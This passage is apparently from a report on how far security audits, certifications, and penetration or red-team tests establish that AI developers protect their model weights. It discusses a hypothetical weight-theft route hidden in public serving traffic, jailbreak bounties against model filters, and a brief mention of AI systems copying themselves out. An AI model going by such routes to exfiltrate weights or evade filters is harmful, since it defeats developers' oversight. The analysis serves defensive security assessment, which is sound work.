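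RAND calls for at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code. The auditor would check a sample of changes for both approvals. Because RAND says it is critical that nobody can bypass the rule, the auditor would also ask an engineer to try to push a change through alone.

An auditor checking the limit on output would read the setting, try to exceed it, and check that it covers every connection of the relevant kind. Deciding whether the limit is low enough is harder. One of RAND's examples is a total of less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, which here would be 10 gigabytes. Another is a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher, with a cap of, say, 50 accounts, which adds up to as much as 600 gigabytes a year. RAND also advises assuming that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth the size of the file, because a compressed or partial copy may work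 well enough. Here a tenth is 100 gigabytes, which somebody who controlled all 50 accounts could take in two months, while a single researcher would need more than eight years. The auditor therefore can't decide from RAND's benchmark alone whether to pass the per-researcher quota.

The developer must keep a protected master copy (a "gold image") of all software that matters to the security of the weights, and frequently compare the running software with it. The auditor would repeat the comparison on some machines, find out who can alter the master copy, and read the records of how staff handled past mismatches.

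Suppose the developer passes all four. A criminal group then spends several months studying the program that serves the model to customers and finds a flaw that its makers don't know about. The flaw is in the approved version, so the running software still matches the master copy. The attackers act through the program's own permissions, so no extra person appears on the access list, and they change no code that needs approval. The limit on output applies to researchers, not to the public service, which has to send out large amounts of text all day. The attackers hide the weights in that traffic and take them slowly.

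The full SL3 benchmark would make this harder because it calls for automatic detection of unusual traffic, tests by an elite team with access to the design and code, and a second, independent layer of security. The auditor could also confirm that the developer has all of these. But automatic detection can miss traffic that resembles normal use, testers can miss a flaw, and two layers that look independent may rely on the same administrator's account. A system that a competent criminal group would probably get through is not at SL3, even if it has every item on the list.

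RAND's criteria can also make a developer look less secure than it is. A developer that gives 130 people access through a very narrow interface would exceed RAND's limit of 100, but might still be safer than one that gives 90 people access through a looser interface. Some of RAND's experts wanted the limit in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unjustified. And because each level includes those below it, an auditor who applied the lists literally could deny a company SL3 over its screen locks, which SL1 requires and which RAND suggests should activate after 60 seconds of inactivity.

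RAND suggests using the benchmarks more modestly, to help determine whether a company consistently falls short of what experts expect at a given level or reaches the same goal by a slightly different route. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs to understand the attacks as well as the benchmarks.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has started to write firmer requirements for SL5, the top level. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, is the group's first draft. It has 43 controls in ten families, nearly all taken from NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, with added guidance for AI.

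The draft covers only measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Its central idea is the "weight enclave", a group of machines at one site that hold the weights, run only approved code and sit inside a larger network with no outside connections. Hardware caps how fast data can leave the enclave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. The group concedes that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible.

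The work left for later versions includes most of the ordinary controls that a highly secure organisation needs, a detailed mapping from the US defence department's Impact Level 6 requirements, and measures aimed specifically at AI systems that try to copy themselves out. A company could therefore satisfy all 43 controls and still be well short of SL5.

An auditor could easily fail a company on some of the controls in this draft. Links between sites need at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. Every entrance to a protected area needs a vestibule with interlocking doors, and wireless devices are not allowed inside. The company must also rescreen its most trusted staff every 13 months. Someone with access to the site and the personnel records could find a violation of any of these in a day or two.

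For other controls, the company sets the details. It decides which operations need two people's approval and how often to test whether data can escape. It also sets the cap on outgoing data, which has to make theft "infeasible within acceptable time scales". SP 800-53 leaves many such values open by design. Once a company has written one down, a checker can test whether the company meets it, but would have no clear basis for failing a company that had chosen a weak value. The company also designates which of its models are dangerous enough to need SL5 protection.

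For an outsider, the draft's weakest point is how it handles building approval. It borrows its construction rules from US intelligence facilities, but makes the company's own chief security officer or site manager the accrediting authority. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It probably does not, at least for the public, because the person signing would work for the company whose claim is in doubt.

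Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI were among those who helped shape the draft. Their involvement probably makes the requirements more practical, but it also means they helped write requirements that their own employers are to be assessed against. The group says that the people it thanks do not necessarily endorse the contents.

Other work may eventually help auditors. NIST, the US standards agency that maintains SP 800-53, is writing its own versions of the controls for AI systems, including their weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for SL5 buildings that only run trained models, with one-way data links and mathematical proofs of how critical components behave. A proof of what a component can't do would be closer to the outcome a level describes than a record that the component is installed. But it would cover only that component, and the buildings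 would have to operate with limited connections and fixed software.

### What an audit of the weights alone would miss

Attackers can also steal a company's knowledge of how to build its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's approach to these secrets. It identifies 44 attack vectors and proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for defending against the same five classes of attacker.

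Several defences that work for weights fail for training methods. The weights are a huge file, so a company can keep them in a few places and limit how fast they can be copied out. A training method may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and copies of it exist in documents, messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their levels around compartmentalisation, which means dividing the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the upper levels this could require isolated facilities and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication.

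An auditor might correctly conclude that a company's weights were at SL3 even though hundreds of its employees could describe how to train the next model. The 2023 theft from OpenAI's internal messaging system was a loss of this kind of knowledge, and an audit of the weights alone could have missed the weakness that allowed it. The difference between securing weights and securing training methods matters most for promises about national security, because a rival state with enough computing power may need only the methods.

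### What level have developers reached?

Published estimates mostly fall between SL2 and SL3, and little public evidence supports them. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but added that this was "not publicly stated anywhere". The estimate deserves some weight because the task force works with the companies' security staff, but outsiders can't see the evidence behind it. An earlier essay, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, also put most companies at SL2 or SL3 and estimated that SL5 might take five years of research and development.

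*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* assesses each company's security from what it has published. Its guess is that OpenAI is slightly above SL2, though OpenAI doesn't say which attackers it is protected against. It calls Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 credible, though the company gave no justification. xAI said its security was sufficient to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor", which the essay calls very implausible. These assessments are an informed reader's guesses, and the companies may have improved their security since.

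*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies broadly at SL3 in 2026, but also describes several security lapses. In one, in April, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. Reaching a model is much easier than stealing its weights, so the incident doesn't refute the estimate, but it is evidence that Anthropic didn't have its contractors' access under control.

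The assessments that the Financial Times reported in December 2026, which put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3, are consistent with the same range. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who guess from the same few public documents tend to guess alike. The range also includes levels on both sides of the most important boundary for ordinary theft. A company at SL3 can probably stop a crime syndicate or a disgruntled researcher, but one at SL2 probably can't. An estimate between SL2 and SL3 therefore doesn't establish whether Anthropic kept its 2025 promise to be highly protected against most attackers.

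### Is a common yardstick worth having?

RAND argued in 2024 that developers and policymakers needed a "shared language" for threats and defences. Its security levels partly provide one. Companies cite them in safety frameworks, and critics use them to describe what they think is missing. The think tank IFP has published a proposal for a national effort to reach SL5. The levels can also help critics question vague claims. When xAI says it can stop a motivated non-state actor, a critic can ask whether it means ten professionals with $1 million and several months, and what evidence it has for that.

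The main danger is that people will read a grade as a guarantee. They can easily shorten "SL4" to "secure against states", but the definition covers most standard state operations and excludes top-priority ones. Stealing the weights of a model that needs SL4 protection may be a top priority for a state. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to treat companies close to automating AI research as top-priority targets, so they aim for SL5. RAND's analysis also mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret. A company would find it significantly harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government used its powers to spy at home. RAND notes that US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security.

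RAND hedged every definition, but the hedges don't help much because more people see a level's number than its definition. A better defense of the levels is that vaguer language also invites false confidence. Telling readers that a company has "industry-leading security" gives them even less idea of which attackers could get in, and no list of measures to ask about. An auditor can also reduce the risk of false confidence by publishing the attacker's assumed resources with any grade, along with the scope and date of the audit.

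The levels are most reliable for showing that a company has not reached one. If an auditor finds that a single researcher can copy the weights to a laptop unnoticed, the company is not at SL3, however "likely" is defined. To confirm that a company is at SL3, the auditor has to assess every serious route to the weights, including routes the auditor hasn't thought of. A finding of "at or below level 3" is therefore easier to defend than "at level 3", provided that the auditor saw enough of the company to find the gaps.

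## What do security certificates and government accreditations establish?

RAND did not design its security levels for certification, so developers point instead to older certificates that auditors issue to all kinds of technology companies. In its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic cited four of these (SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and CSA STAR Level 2) as part of how it met the standard. These certificates exist largely to reassure customers that a supplier will protect their data. Developers often keep model weights on the same servers as customer data, so an audit of how they protect the data gives some evidence of how well they protect the weights. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on which servers the company asked the auditor to examine.

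### How accountants produce a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, based on criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. arc42's *SOC 2*, a reference page for software architects, notes that the process produces a report, not a certificate. Anthropic, like many companies, still lists SOC 2 among its certifications.

For a SOC 2 report, the company's managers describe the system, choose which of five subjects the report will cover (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy) and list the controls they rely on. The criteria for these subjects set goals, such as restricting access to authorised people, and the company mostly decides how to meet them. The managers then sign a statement that the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed. In a Type 2 report, they also state that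 the controls worked over a given period. An accountant tests the controls and gives an opinion on the same points. The report also describes the tests and their results, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

A Type 2 report is more useful than a Type 1 report because it covers a period of time, while a Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on a single date. For example, *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), a report on the British technology company ANS Group, covers only security, from August 1, 2024 to July 31, 2025. Its pages are labeled "Commercial in Confidence". Companies usually show these reports to customers who agree to keep them private, so the public often learns only that a report exists.

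The company also decides what the report covers. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) can apply to a whole organisation, a division, an operating unit or one type of information. A developer could therefore get a clean report on the service that answers customers' questions and leave out the cluster where it trains its next model. OpenAI lists its audits by product, which suits customers checking a product they are buying. But a training cluster isn't a product, so outsiders can't tell from the list whether any audit covered one.

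Even within the scope, the accountant judges the controls against the company's own aims. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023), a sample report from an industry body, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls provide "reasonable assurance that service commitments and system requirements were achieved". Service commitments are the company's promises to its customers, so a developer that has never promised customers it will protect its weights from theft can't fail on that point.

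### What 25 clean records can prove

Suppose a developer does include its weights, and one of its controls is that a second person must approve every request for access to them. Staff made 2,000 such requests during the year. The accountant picks 25 at random and finds from the records that a second person properly approved each one.

If a share *p* of all the approvals were faulty, the chance of drawing 25 good ones would be about (1 − *p*)^25, which is 5% when *p* is 11.3%. After a clean sample, the accountant can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 11% of the approvals were faulty, which in this example would be more than 200.

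Larger samples help, but slowly:

| Records checked, with no faults found | Highest fault rate not excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

(The figures assume that the sample is a small part of all the records.)

Accountants developed sampling for questions where a few errors don't matter much. If a company records one invoice in a hundred wrongly, its accounts may still be roughly right. But a single faulty approval could let someone take the weights. If exactly one of the 2,000 approvals was faulty, a sample of 25 had a 1.25% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the accountant would have to check 1,900 approvals.

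A computer can check all 2,000 requests for a second approval that is missing or came from the requester. It would be much less likely to detect a colleague who approves every request without reading it. If somebody reached the weights without using the approval system, there would be no record to check. Anthropic's controls still had some bypasses in 2025, so an auditor would want to look for access outside the system as well as test the requests made through it.

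### ISO 27001 and ISO 42001

Under ISO 27001, an international standard, auditors certify how a company manages security. The company decides which parts of its organisation the certificate will cover, identifies the risks to their information, and chooses how to deal with each one. It compares its choices with a list of 93 controls and explains any it leaves out. A certification body then checks that the company follows this process, returns about once a year, and does a fuller audit every three years.

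A company may deal with a risk by accepting it. It could consider the theft of its weights by a foreign state, decide that preventing it would cost too much, record that a manager accepts the risk, and still be certified. This would fulfill the standard's purpose, because somebody responsible would have made the decision knowingly. But a customer could not tell from the certificate that the company had accepted the risk.

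ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to managing AI. The company sets policies for its AI systems, assigns responsibility for them, and assesses how they could affect people. Security is one of many topics the standard covers, so an ISO 42001 certificate provides little evidence of how well a company protects its model weights from theft, even when the company lists it among its security credentials.

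Under all three schemes, the company pays the auditor and sets the scope of the audit. None of the schemes requires the company to show that it could stop a state or any other particular class of attacker.

| Scheme | What the auditor examines | What outsiders usually get | When the weights come into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether chosen controls were well designed and worked over a period | A full report, under a confidentiality agreement | If the company includes the systems that hold them |
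| ISO 27001 | Whether the company runs a process for managing security risks | A short certificate stating the scope | If they fall within the scope, and then as one of many risks |
| ISO 42001 | Whether the company runs a process for managing AI | A short certificate stating the scope | If the company treats their theft as a risk of its AI systems |

### The US government's route

FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for cloud services, is more demanding. An agency that wants to use a cloud service grades its own system low, moderate or high, according to the harm the agency would suffer if the system's information leaked, changed or became unavailable. Each grade has had a matching baseline of controls selected from SP 800-53, the catalogue that the draft SL5 Standard draws on. The High baseline has roughly 400 controls.

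"High" therefore describes the agency's information, not how dangerous a model would be if stolen. An agency could use the world's most capable model to draft public notices and correctly grade its system low.

Under FedRAMP's traditional process:

1. The provider documents how its service meets each control in the baseline.
2. An independent assessor tests the service and writes a report.
3. A senior agency official, called the authorising official, decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk, and signs an authorisation to operate.
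4. FedRAMP reviews the documents and lists the service, so that other agencies can reuse the work.
5. The provider keeps reporting on its security, a stage known as continuous monitoring, which in practice often meant monthly scans for known software flaws.

Government accreditation has advantages over a SOC 2 report. The government chooses most of the controls, and its reviewers can challenge the assessor's work. Providers that lie to win federal business also risk prosecution. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that prosecutors have charged a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture with misrepresenting a cloud platform's security. They allege that the employee hid deficiencies from the assessors and told others to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations. The employee has pleaded not guilty. If the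 allegation is true, the case shows how a provider can mislead an assessor who relies on demonstrations.

As with the commercial certificates, the company under assessment hires and pays the assessor.

#### The 2026 reforms

FedRAMP is replacing this process. In a reform proposal, it described its older type of certification as a check at one point in time, "based primarily on a review of filed paperwork". A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, relies more on automated evidence and measures of results called Key Security Indicators. FedRAMP will stop accepting new certifications of the older type in June 2027.

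Automated evidence could help with the sampling problem, because software can check every server's settings every day. But the reforms also give providers more freedom. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the programme has removed most of the values it used to set within the SP 800-53 baselines and expects providers to choose their own. As with the draft SL5 Standard, a provider may therefore pass by meeting a weak value that it chose itself. FedRAMP has also replaced providers' mandatory lists of planned repairs with lists of "Accepted Weaknesses". It explained that providers had mostly used the old lists to accept weaknesses for long periods.

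FedRAMP now grants "certifications" instead of "authorisations" because too many people thought an authorisation meant the whole government had accepted the risk. It has also replaced Low, Moderate and High with Classes B, C and D, and added an entry-level Class A. The classes indicate how much evidence a provider supplies to agencies, or in FedRAMP's words "the level of assurance provided, not the level of security or protection provided". FedRAMP adds that many services with excellent security choose a lower class to keep their prices down. A Class B service may therefore be safer than a Class C one, so an outsider can't use the classes to rank developers by security.

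### Which AI services are authorised, and are the weights inside?

By late 2026, agencies could use models from the leading developers through several approved services. The assessors often examined another company's environment rather than the developer's.

| Service | FedRAMP status | Who runs the assessed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Government versions of ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API | Class C (Moderate), under the 20x pilot | OpenAI |
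| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock, in Amazon's government cloud | High | Amazon |
| Claude for Government | High | Palantir |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock, in Amazon's government cloud | High | Amazon |
| Claude on Google's Vertex AI | High | Google |
| Claude Enterprise, sold directly by Anthropic | In process for Moderate | Anthropic |
| Gemini for Government | Class B (Low), under the 20x pilot | Google |

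The details come from OpenAI (2026), Anthropic's *Claude for government*, AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) and Will's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (2026). Will also reports that no service had yet reached Class D through the 20x route. Agencies can also run Gemini for Government at a higher level by setting it up inside Google's FedRAMP High environment, according to Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government*.

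Anthropic had no FedRAMP approval for an environment of its own. The government lists Claude for Government under Palantir's name because it runs on Palantir's platform. The FedRAMP "High" status is evidence about how Palantir, Amazon and Google protect the systems they run for agencies, but it provides almost no evidence about the systems on which Anthropic trains its models.

FedRAMP approves services, and Anthropic points out that models are "software components, not cloud services". A developer can therefore put new models into a service that already has approval. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this with its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026. A newer model's weights may be much more valuable to a thief than the weights the service held when it was assessed.

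#### Where the boundary falls

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) sets out what an assessment has to cover. The provider must include everything likely to handle federal customer data, or likely to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. It can leave out the rest. Applied to an AI developer, the rule would probably work out like this:

- **Servers that run the model for agencies** are inside, because they process the agencies' questions. They also hold a copy of the weights.
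- **The system that delivers new weights to those servers** is arguably inside, since someone who tampered with it could affect the agencies' data.
- **Training clusters, researchers' copies and backups** are probably outside, unless they hold federal data or could easily affect it.
- **Servers for ordinary customers** are outside if they are separate from the government version.

The provider decides which systems to submit for accreditation and documents that scope. Agencies can examine OpenAI's scope document through its trust portal, but the public can't tell which systems are covered from an announcement that the service has reached "FedRAMP Moderate". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes the approved products as separate versions that lack some commercial features, so their approval doesn't automatically extend to everything else OpenAI runs.

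Leaving systems with a negligible effect on federal information out of the assessment makes sense for agencies. FedRAMP argued in an earlier draft that assessing them could make security worse by spreading everyone's effort too thinly. But a thief could copy the weights from a research cluster without touching any federal data, and the FedRAMP certification would still be accurate.

FedRAMP's criteria for prioritizing AI services also focus on customers' data. FedRAMP (2025) required a guarantee that model information derived from training on a customer's data would not leave the customer's environment without the customer's permission. It set no condition about theft of the developer's own weights.

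#### Defense Department levels

The Defense Department has its own scale of impact levels for cloud services. Broadly, Level 2 is for public and other less sensitive information, Levels 4 and 5 are for controlled but unclassified information, and Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. AWS says that OpenAI's models on Amazon Bedrock have approval for Levels 4 and 5. Claude is also available at those levels and in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret regions.

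The copies of the weights in classified regions are probably among the best protected anywhere, but neither the impact levels nor FedRAMP covers copies held elsewhere.

### Accredited services that hackers breached

Ideally, an outsider would compare how often hackers breach certified and uncertified companies, but a fair comparison is hard. Companies that seek certificates may have cared more about security to begin with, and they may also be larger and more attractive targets. Companies with better monitoring also notice more of their breaches. Even a reliable finding that certified companies lose less customer data to criminals would be little evidence of whether a developer could stop a state from stealing its weights.

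An accredited system can still suffer a serious breach. In 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a Microsoft cloud service for government customers that FedRAMP had authorised. Dudley and Burke report that the hackers stole data and emails from the commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and other senior officials. The breach is strong evidence against treating authorisation as a guarantee against state hackers, though one such breach doesn't prove that the controls were useless.

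The same investigation describes how FedRAMP approved a more secure Microsoft product, GCC High, despite its own reviewers' doubts. The reviewers wanted diagrams showing how data moved through the service and where Microsoft encrypted it. Over three years they spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with the company, but never got the detail they wanted. According to a former reviewer, two assessment firms hired by Microsoft told FedRAMP privately that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed.

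FedRAMP ended its review of Microsoft's GCC High in 2023, then reopened it under a new director. The second team finished reviewing only two of the product's many services and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway in December 2024, with conditions and a cover report listing the deficiencies, partly because several agencies already used the product and a refusal would have disrupted their work.

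FedRAMP's reviewers wrote that they could not tell how secure the system was, and the companies' replies, though serious, don't change that finding. Microsoft maintains that its cloud products meet federal requirements, and its representative said that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted. Kratos, one of the assessment firms, denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet.

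In 2025, the Justice Department learned from journalists that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain sensitive cloud systems, including GCC High. Microsoft said it had told department officials about this before 2020, but acknowledged that its written security plan had not mentioned it. Microsoft has since ended the practice on government systems. ProPublica asked Kratos about a similar arrangement in the Defense Department's cloud, and Kratos replied that its work determines "if security controls are documented accurately". An accurate document can still omit the people whose access matters most, and for model weights these could easily include a cloud provider's maintenance staff.

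FedRAMP aims to give agencies enough information to judge a cloud service's security for themselves. The General Services Administration, which runs the programme, now says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". Agencies can ask for the full file on a service and question the provider, but the public doesn't get the file or a judgement from FedRAMP on whether the service is secure enough.

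### Certificates as a tested floor

Defenders of certificates can reasonably say that a certificate should only be expected to show that someone outside the company has tested for a minimum level of security. FedRAMP (2026) treats SOC 2 in roughly this way. It accepts a Type 2 report from the past 12 months as a basis for Class A, which it considers adequate for pilots, testing and uses with very little risk.

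The baseline security that a certificate establishes matters because a routine audit tends to catch the ordinary failures that criminals exploit, such as outdated software and accounts left open after people leave the company. Many of the measures RAND lists for SL1 address these failures. Preparing for an audit also makes a company record who has access to what, and anyone who later wanted to examine the security of the weights more closely would need those records.

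Outsiders can learn more from a failure than from a pass. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of developers with good basic security would get a clean report, and so would 80% of those without it. An observer who initially thought a developer had a 50% chance of having good basic security should raise that to only 54% after a clean report, but lower it to 20% after a bad one. Most established technology companies can get a clean report, so having one doesn't distinguish them much.

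How much a certificate shows about the security of weights also depends on its scope. Establishing a minimum level of security for the customer service doesn't help if a thief gets in through the research cluster. Developers could make their certificates considerably more informative by stating publicly whether the scope includes every environment where they keep weights, and by naming any it leaves out. They could do this in general terms, without describing the defences or giving the locations.

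### Audit criteria written for AI

Some organisations are trying to fix the scope problem by writing criteria specifically for AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) instruct auditors of companies that develop and train models to obtain any SOC 2 or ISO reports and confirm that independent audits cover the training environments, the systems that supply training data, and the infrastructure that runs the models. An auditor who did this would notice if a developer had certified only its customer service.

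The guidelines also address incomplete records. Before sampling a company's models, the auditor should get a full list of those it developed or modified during the period and compare it with training logs and other records. This might reveal a forgotten experimental model. The auditor could also compare the list of people with access to the weights with server logs, which might reveal someone who had bypassed the approval system.

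Auditors are also told to check that the company signs its weights cryptographically, tracks versions and validates the files before using them. These measures protect well against tampering, because a changed file no longer matches its signature. They don't prevent copying, and a stolen file is identical to the original, so its signature remains valid. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a developer had "secured" its weights in this sense even after a thief had copied them.

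Many of the instructions require the auditor to confirm that a process exists but don't specify how good it must be. For example, auditors must check that measures against model theft protect the interfaces through which customers use a model, but the instructions don't specify how resistant those measures must be. The guidelines leave that to auditors' professional judgement, which is sensible while the technology changes so quickly. However, two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same developer, and the developer could hire the more lenient one.

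Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own criteria and adjust the scope of an audit as problems emerge, with standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also propose waiting periods before people move between industry and audit roles, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

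The GCC High case supports most of these proposals, but it also suggests that overseeing auditors isn't enough. FedRAMP already had power over the assessment firms and used it to put Kratos on a corrective plan, over the firm's objections. FedRAMP still approved a product that its own reviewers could not assess, because agencies already depended on it. A body that oversaw AI auditors would face the same pressure if it had to rule on a developer whose models the government was already using.

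## What do penetration tests, red-team exercises and bug bounties prove?

An auditor who certifies a company works through a list of controls, but a thief needs only one way past them, so companies also pay people to attack their systems. These attackers may find a gap that nobody had listed, such as a forgotten server or two minor flaws that are dangerous together.

Testers who get in show that the developer has a weakness, but if they fail, its defences may be good, or the testers may have been too few, too rushed or not allowed near the weak spots.

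### How each kind of test works

In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to look for weaknesses in an agreed set of systems, often over a few weeks. They look for outdated software, careless settings and weak passwords, try to exploit each weakness to confirm it, and rank the results by seriousness. They aim to find as many weaknesses as possible, so they may not follow any of them all the way to the weights.

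A red-team exercise is closer to a real theft than a penetration test is. The attackers have a goal, such as copying a particular file, and may deceive staff or enter buildings as well as hack. Usually only a few managers know about the exercise, so it also tests whether the defenders notice the attack. Anthropic's 2025 threat analysis divides an attack into phases that such a team would have to get through: getting initial access (through an employee's laptop, a supplier, an office or a cloud server), widening that access, and then reaching the weights and getting them out. The team can stop once it finds one path to its goal, so it may leave many other weaknesses unexamined.

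A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for valid reports of security flaws, under published rules about what people may attack. It can attract far more people than any testing firm employs, but nobody knows how many skilled people have looked, or how hard. Participants also choose their own targets and tend to prefer systems they can reach from the internet, which should not include the internal systems that hold weights.

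### What decides how much a test proves

The most important condition of a test is which systems the testers may attack. Copies of the weights exist in several environments, some owned by cloud providers, and a developer can't authorise an attack on another company's data centre. A team could spend months failing to break into the public service while the research cluster, which it had no permission to attack, was easy to break into.

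Companies often give testers an ordinary employee's account, because the testers would otherwise spend weeks of paid time waiting for somebody to fall for a trick. This head start makes a failed attack more informative and a successful one less so. If a team that starts inside the company and has the design documents still can't reach the weights, an outside criminal group would probably fail too. But if the team succeeds, it has shown only that someone who already had that access could do it.

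The same applies to time and money. A clean result from three people working for two weeks is little evidence that a developer could stop a crime syndicate of the kind RAND describes. It is harder to say who could imitate a state. Some defences also take time to test. A limit on outgoing data may mean that copying the weights takes a week or more, so a team that reached them in the last few days of an exercise could not find out whether anyone would have stopped the transfer.

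If the defenders know the dates of the test, they will probably watch more closely than usual, and the result will overstate how quickly they would notice a real intruder. A team that never tried to reach the weights hasn't tested the weights' protection. To avoid taking the real weights, testers can try to steal a decoy file of the same size, stored in the same place and behind the same controls.

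It also matters who decides which results to publish. If a developer with a serious weakness commissions four independent tests, each with a 30% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one misses it is over 99%. A developer that can choose to publish only the most favorable result will therefore nearly always have one that missed the weakness, and readers learn almost nothing from it.

### What a clean result is worth

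Of 200 hypothetical developers, 100 have a weakness that would let a criminal group reach the weights. Each developer undergoes a test that finds such a weakness 30% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. The test finds the weakness in 30 developers and gives a clean result to the other 70 that have it, as well as to all 100 that don't. A clean result should therefore raise an observer's confidence that a developer has no such weakness from 50% to about 59% (100/170).

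If the test finds 90% of weaknesses, only ten weak developers get a clean result, and confidence rises to 100/110, or about 91%. In general, if the odds start even, a clean result from a test that finds a weakness with probability *d* raises confidence to 1/(2 − *d*).

Even odds may be generous to the developer, so the table also gives results for an observer who starts out only 10% confident that there is no weakness.

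| Chance that the test finds an existing weakness | Confidence after a clean result, starting from 50% | Confidence after a clean result, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59% | 14% |
| 60% | 71% | 22% |
| 90% | 91% | 53% |
| 99% | 99% | 92% |

There are reasons to start with low confidence in a developer's security. In June 2026, an unnamed official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had used one of the company's models to test highly secure government systems, and that the model had found vulnerabilities (KIRO 7, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). People disagree about how to interpret this result (The Next Web, 2026), and it is not evidence that an enemy ever got in. But if some of the government's most closely guarded systems had weaknesses, an observer shouldn't assume that a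 fast-growing AI company has none. A clean test result also becomes weaker evidence as attackers get better tools, because testers who worked by hand in 2025 may have missed flaws that an AI system would find today.

A 30% chance of detection is not especially pessimistic. If half the possible routes to the weights are in scope, and the testers find 60% of the weaknesses on those routes, they find 30% overall. More time could raise that to at most 50%. At that rate, if there was an even chance of a weakness before the test, finding nothing would justify 67% confidence that there is none. To do better, the developer has to widen the scope.

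Repeating a test helps only if the tests are different. Matching one test that has a 90% chance of detection would take seven independent tests with a 30% chance each. Seven tests by the same firm, with the same rules and the same systems out of bounds, would be worth much less.

A break-in is much stronger evidence than a clean result. If a test never reports false weaknesses, a single success proves that a weakness existed. But real tests sometimes raise false alarms. If the test with a 30% detection rate also wrongly reported a weakness at 20 of the 100 sound developers, only 30 of its 50 reports would be right. An observer could then be only 60% confident that a reported weakness was real, and 53% confident, rather than 59%, that a developer with a clean result was sound. This is a good reason to ask testers for proof that they reached something, such as the decoy file. A list of possible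 flaws is weaker evidence because some of them may not be exploitable.

A developer will usually fix the weakness that the testers used, and can then truthfully say that the finding is out of date. But the fix doesn't address why nobody inside the company had noticed the weakness, so an observer should still expect the system to have more weaknesses than they did before the test, unless the developer has also looked for similar ones.

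### What developers have disclosed

Developers disclose much more about tests of their models' refusals than about tests of their own security. The two are easy to confuse because both can be called "red-teaming" or "bug bounties".

In its May 2025 report, Anthropic described a bounty that pays for universal jailbreaks. It ran an early version with HackerOne, a company that manages bounties, on filters guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7, then moved it to Claude Opus 4. Participants tried to get the model to answer a set of test questions. The bounty, along with other testing, found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Someone who finds a jailbreak gets forbidden answers from a model that Anthropic still controls, but is no closer to obtaining the weights.

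Anthropic wrote in the same report that it used red-team exercises to find gaps in its controls and regularly engaged "world-class penetration testers" to look for weaknesses that could compromise the protection of the weights. It also planned to bring in outside experts more often. But it did not name the testers, list the systems they could attack or report what they found. Readers can conclude that tests took place, but they can't tell which row of the table above applies.

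In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had completed a goal called "World-class internal red-teaming" ahead of schedule. The company had built an automated system for attacking its biological-weapons filters and compared it with participants in its bounties between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It needed one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. This is impressive evidence about how to test filters, but it is no evidence about whether somebody could steal the weights, because the system didn't attack the computers that store the model.

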